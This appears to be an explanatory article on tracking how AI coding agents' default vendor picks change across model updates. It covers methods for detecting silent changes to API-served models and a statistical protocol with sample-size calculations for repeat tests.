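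Amplifying attributes the increase to the model generation because Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 share a January 2026 cutoff and build at nearly the same rate. The two models also agreed on whether to build or buy in 95% of the 248 prompts that both answered, compared with the roughly 67% expected by chance given their build rates. But Amplifying ran the three older models in February and the two newer ones in June. Any change between those dates to Claude Code, or to the web pages it reads, would also affect both newer models and none of the older ones. Running Opus 4.6 again in June would have shown how much of the increase came from the models.

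The two newer models agreed less often on the exact tool, in 80% of prompts. Two runs of one model in February had a similar agreement rate, 81%, so part of the disagreement over brands is probably chance. However, Amplifying compared the newer models by each one's most common pick, which should vary less than a single run. Some of the disagreement isn't chance, because on the feature flag wording that always led Fable to PostHog, Opus 4.8 chose PostHog five times, LaunchDarkly three times and Statsig once.

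Counting how many categories changed leader is a poor measure of change. Amplifying reports that six did and 13 didn't, excluding one that depends mostly on the mix of projects. Zustand losing its lead by 14 picks to 16 counts as a change, but shadcn/ui falling from 90% to 52% among interface components doesn't, because it still came first. Vercel also kept its category, but in the browser app it went from getting every deployment pick to tying with Cloudflare Pages at seven each. Stripe's rise from 91% to 100% of payment picks may be due to chance, which would produce a result at least that high about one time in five if nothing had changed.

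### A silent update inside an experiment

Blankenstein and colleagues accessed DeepSeek through the name "deepseek-chat", which always points to the company's latest model, so a silent update distorted their first DeepSeek results.

An update in the middle of an experiment is easy to mistake for random variation. Suppose an update changes a tool's share by 30 percentage points before the last of three runs. The standard deviation across the runs would be about 17 points, whereas chance alone would produce about two points with 500 independent picks in each run. A researcher who averaged the runs would report a share that matches neither version of the model.

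An earlier version of the paper, which labels the model DeepSeek R1, reported a tool distance of 0.292 and a position distance of 0.443. The team then collected all the DeepSeek data again with a single version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and the tool distance fell to 0.249 while the position distance rose to 0.504. The combined score, which is the average of the two distances, hardly moved, from 0.367 to 0.377, so on its own it would not have shown either change.

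### How to detect a change from outside

Outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's weights, but they can check whether it still answers in the same way. The cheapest method uses log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest candidates. These fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged, so the researchers repeat the request and compare averages from two periods:

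*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are token *i*'s average log-probabilities in the first and second period, and *n* is the number of tokens. To find out whether *S* is larger than chance would produce, they use a permutation test. A program pools the answers from both periods, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recalculates *S* for each split. The *p*-value is the fraction of splits with an *S* at least as large as the real one.

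The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They had no list of true changes to check against, so they counted only large jumps, where *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but 6.9 endpoint-years of data is too little to rule out a true rate of about 0.4 per endpoint per year.

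Chauvin and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log-probabilities. To avoid needing them, they use border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely reply. At a very low temperature, a tiny change in the tokens' scores breaks the tie. If the score of one of two tied tokens rises by 0.05, its probability rises from 50% to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at a temperature of 0.01.

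The researchers send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that get more than one answer, which they call border inputs. They sample each of these 50 times as a reference. Later they send five border inputs three times each and calculate the total variation distance between the new answers and the reference. They monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes.

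Other methods compare longer answers. Leshin and colleagues build a behavioural fingerprint from the answers to a fixed set of prompts and check whether it changes over time. Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced, asks whether two sets of answers could come from the same model. If *k* measures how similar two answers are, it calculates

MMD² = (mean *k* within set A) + (mean *k* within set B) − 2 × (mean *k* between A and B)

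The measured difference between two sets of answers is near zero when answers from different sets are as similar to each other as answers from the same set. Similarity is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token.

Chauvin and colleagues tested these approaches on small open models they had altered slightly, for example with one extra training step. The accuracy in the table is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.50. The border-input result comes from the later study, which used nine models instead of the first study's five.

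| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | Hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | likely first tokens after "x" | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | first tokens of five tied prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
| Fixed exam | scores on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |

Model equality testing does better at temperature 0, where it reached 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year in the later study. The comparison also covers only subtle changes, and a less sensitive method may be enough to detect that a provider has swapped in another model.

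### What a detected change means for defaults

These methods can raise an alarm even when an agent still picks the same vendors, because they respond to changes as small as one training step, and some respond to new hardware. An update's effect on a default depends on how close the choice already was. If an update lowered a vendor's score relative to its only rival by 0.2, a vendor with 50% of picks would fall to 45%, while one with 95% would fall only to 94%. Contested categories should therefore change more often after small updates, although a vendor with a large share can still fall when a new model arrives, as shadcn/ui did.

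The defaults may also have changed even if a detector finds no difference. These methods query the model directly, so they miss new skills or instructions in Claude Code, changes to a search engine, and new pages on a vendor's site. A test of the first token can miss a setting that only makes answers shorter. A provider that sends different kinds of request to different models could change the one that handles long coding tasks without changing the one that answers the test prompt "x". It could also recognise the test prompts and keep giving them the old answers, though Chauvin and colleagues think being caught would harm its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

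An experimenter can make the best use of a cheap detector by running it every day and repeating the expensive vendor test when it signals a change. The full test is still worth repeating at regular intervals to catch changes in the harness or the web.

### What providers disclose

Public records explain few of the detected changes. Of the eight changes found with border inputs, one clearly matches an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. A customer who kept using the old name would have received the new model's choices. Two other changes, on endpoints that different companies ran for DeepSeek-V3-0324, may be related to a similar redirect that Together announced six days earlier.

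In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed or denied the particular changes.

An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can still change in behavior if another company runs it. Such models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes, although they also made up many of the endpoints tested. The published weights stay the same, but a hosting company may compress the model to save money or run it with different software. The safest option for an experimenter who needs certainty is to download the weights and run the model on their own machines.

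### A protocol for repeat tests

To measure change over time, the experimenter has to keep everything else about the test the same, including the prompts, starting projects, replies to the agent's questions and rules for counting a pick. If a language model labels the picks, it may also have changed, so one fixed version should label the old and new transcripts together.

The most useful addition is a control, a pinned snapshot that the experimenter runs on both dates. For the change in self-written code between February and June, the calculation would be

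*p*(new, June) − *p*(old, February) = [*p*(new, June) − *p*(old, June)] + [*p*(old, June) − *p*(old, February)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new model, with the harness and the web held constant. The second is the effect of everything else that changed. Opus 4.6 built its own solution in 13.7% of picks in February, and Opus 4.8 did so in 20.5% in June. If Opus 4.6 had been run again in June and had done so in 18% of picks, only 2.5 points of the 6.8-point increase would have come from the newer model.

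When experimenters suspect a silent update, they can no longer test the old version, but they can use a snapshot of another model as the control. If the snapshot's choices stay the same while the unpinned model's choices change, the most likely cause is a change in the unpinned model. Providers retire snapshots, as Google did with the Gemini preview, so experimenters should choose one that will remain available for the whole study and use a detector to check it for changes.

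The log should include the harness version, system prompt, skills, search queries and results, and a copy of every page the agent read. The experimenter can then run the new model once on the live web and once on the saved pages. The live run shows what users now get, and the run on saved pages helps show whether the model or the web changed. Saved pages matter most for agents that search often, such as Codex, which searched in nearly every session of Armature's test. Alternating runs of the old and new models over several days keeps a temporary fault from affecting only one of them.

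#### Testing the difference

The experimenter can measure the change by the total variation distance between the distributions of choices on the two dates, and use a permutation test to check whether it is larger than chance would produce. To test whether the answers to these particular prompts changed, the experimenter shuffles individual runs between the dates, but only among runs of the same prompt. To draw a conclusion about similar prompts, the experimenter instead swaps the dates of all the runs of a prompt together, because those runs are not independent evidence.

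The second test needs more prompts than most studies have. With five wordings there are only 2⁵ = 32 ways to swap the dates. Swapping all five gives the same distance as swapping none, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. With Ong and Vikati's five wordings in one project, even a complete switch from Prisma to Drizzle couldn't be significant at the 5% level.

Testing many categories makes false alarms likely. With 20 independent categories and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of categories, which gives 0.0025. A permutation test that swaps whole prompts can produce a p-value that low only with ten or more wordings per category.

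### How many runs are enough

Suppose a product's share falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂. The number of independent runs needed on each date is approximately

*n* = [ *z*₁ √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *z*₂ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p̄* is the average of the two shares. For a 5% threshold, *z*₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, *z*₂ is 0.84. For a fall from 60% to 45%, *p̄* is 0.525, and the formula gives (1.384 + 0.588)² / 0.15², or 173 runs per date.

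| Fall in share | Runs per date, one category | Runs per date, corrected for 20 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 45% | 173 | 330 |
| 90% to 80% | 199 | 380 |
| 50% to 40% | 388 | 738 |

The last row covers a fall of the size Ong and Vikati reported for BullMQ, which they measured from ten picks per model. At 330 runs per category on each date, testing 20 categories on two dates would take 13,200 runs, and a control would require more.

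These numbers assume that every run is independent, as if each used a different prompt and the second date had a new set. Reusing the same prompts on both dates lowers the requirement, because the experimenter can compare each prompt with itself. If a fraction *b* of prompts drop the product and a fraction *c* switch to it, the number of prompts needed, with one run of each per date, is about

*n* = [ *z*₁ √(*b* + *c*) + *z*₂ √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) ]² / (*b* − *c*)²

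Repeat runs of the same prompt gave different results about 19% of the time in Ong and Vikati's test, so an agent will switch to a product on some prompts and away from it on others even without an update. If the agent drops the product on 22% of prompts and switches to it on 7%, the product's share still falls by 15 points, and about 99 prompts are enough to detect the fall.
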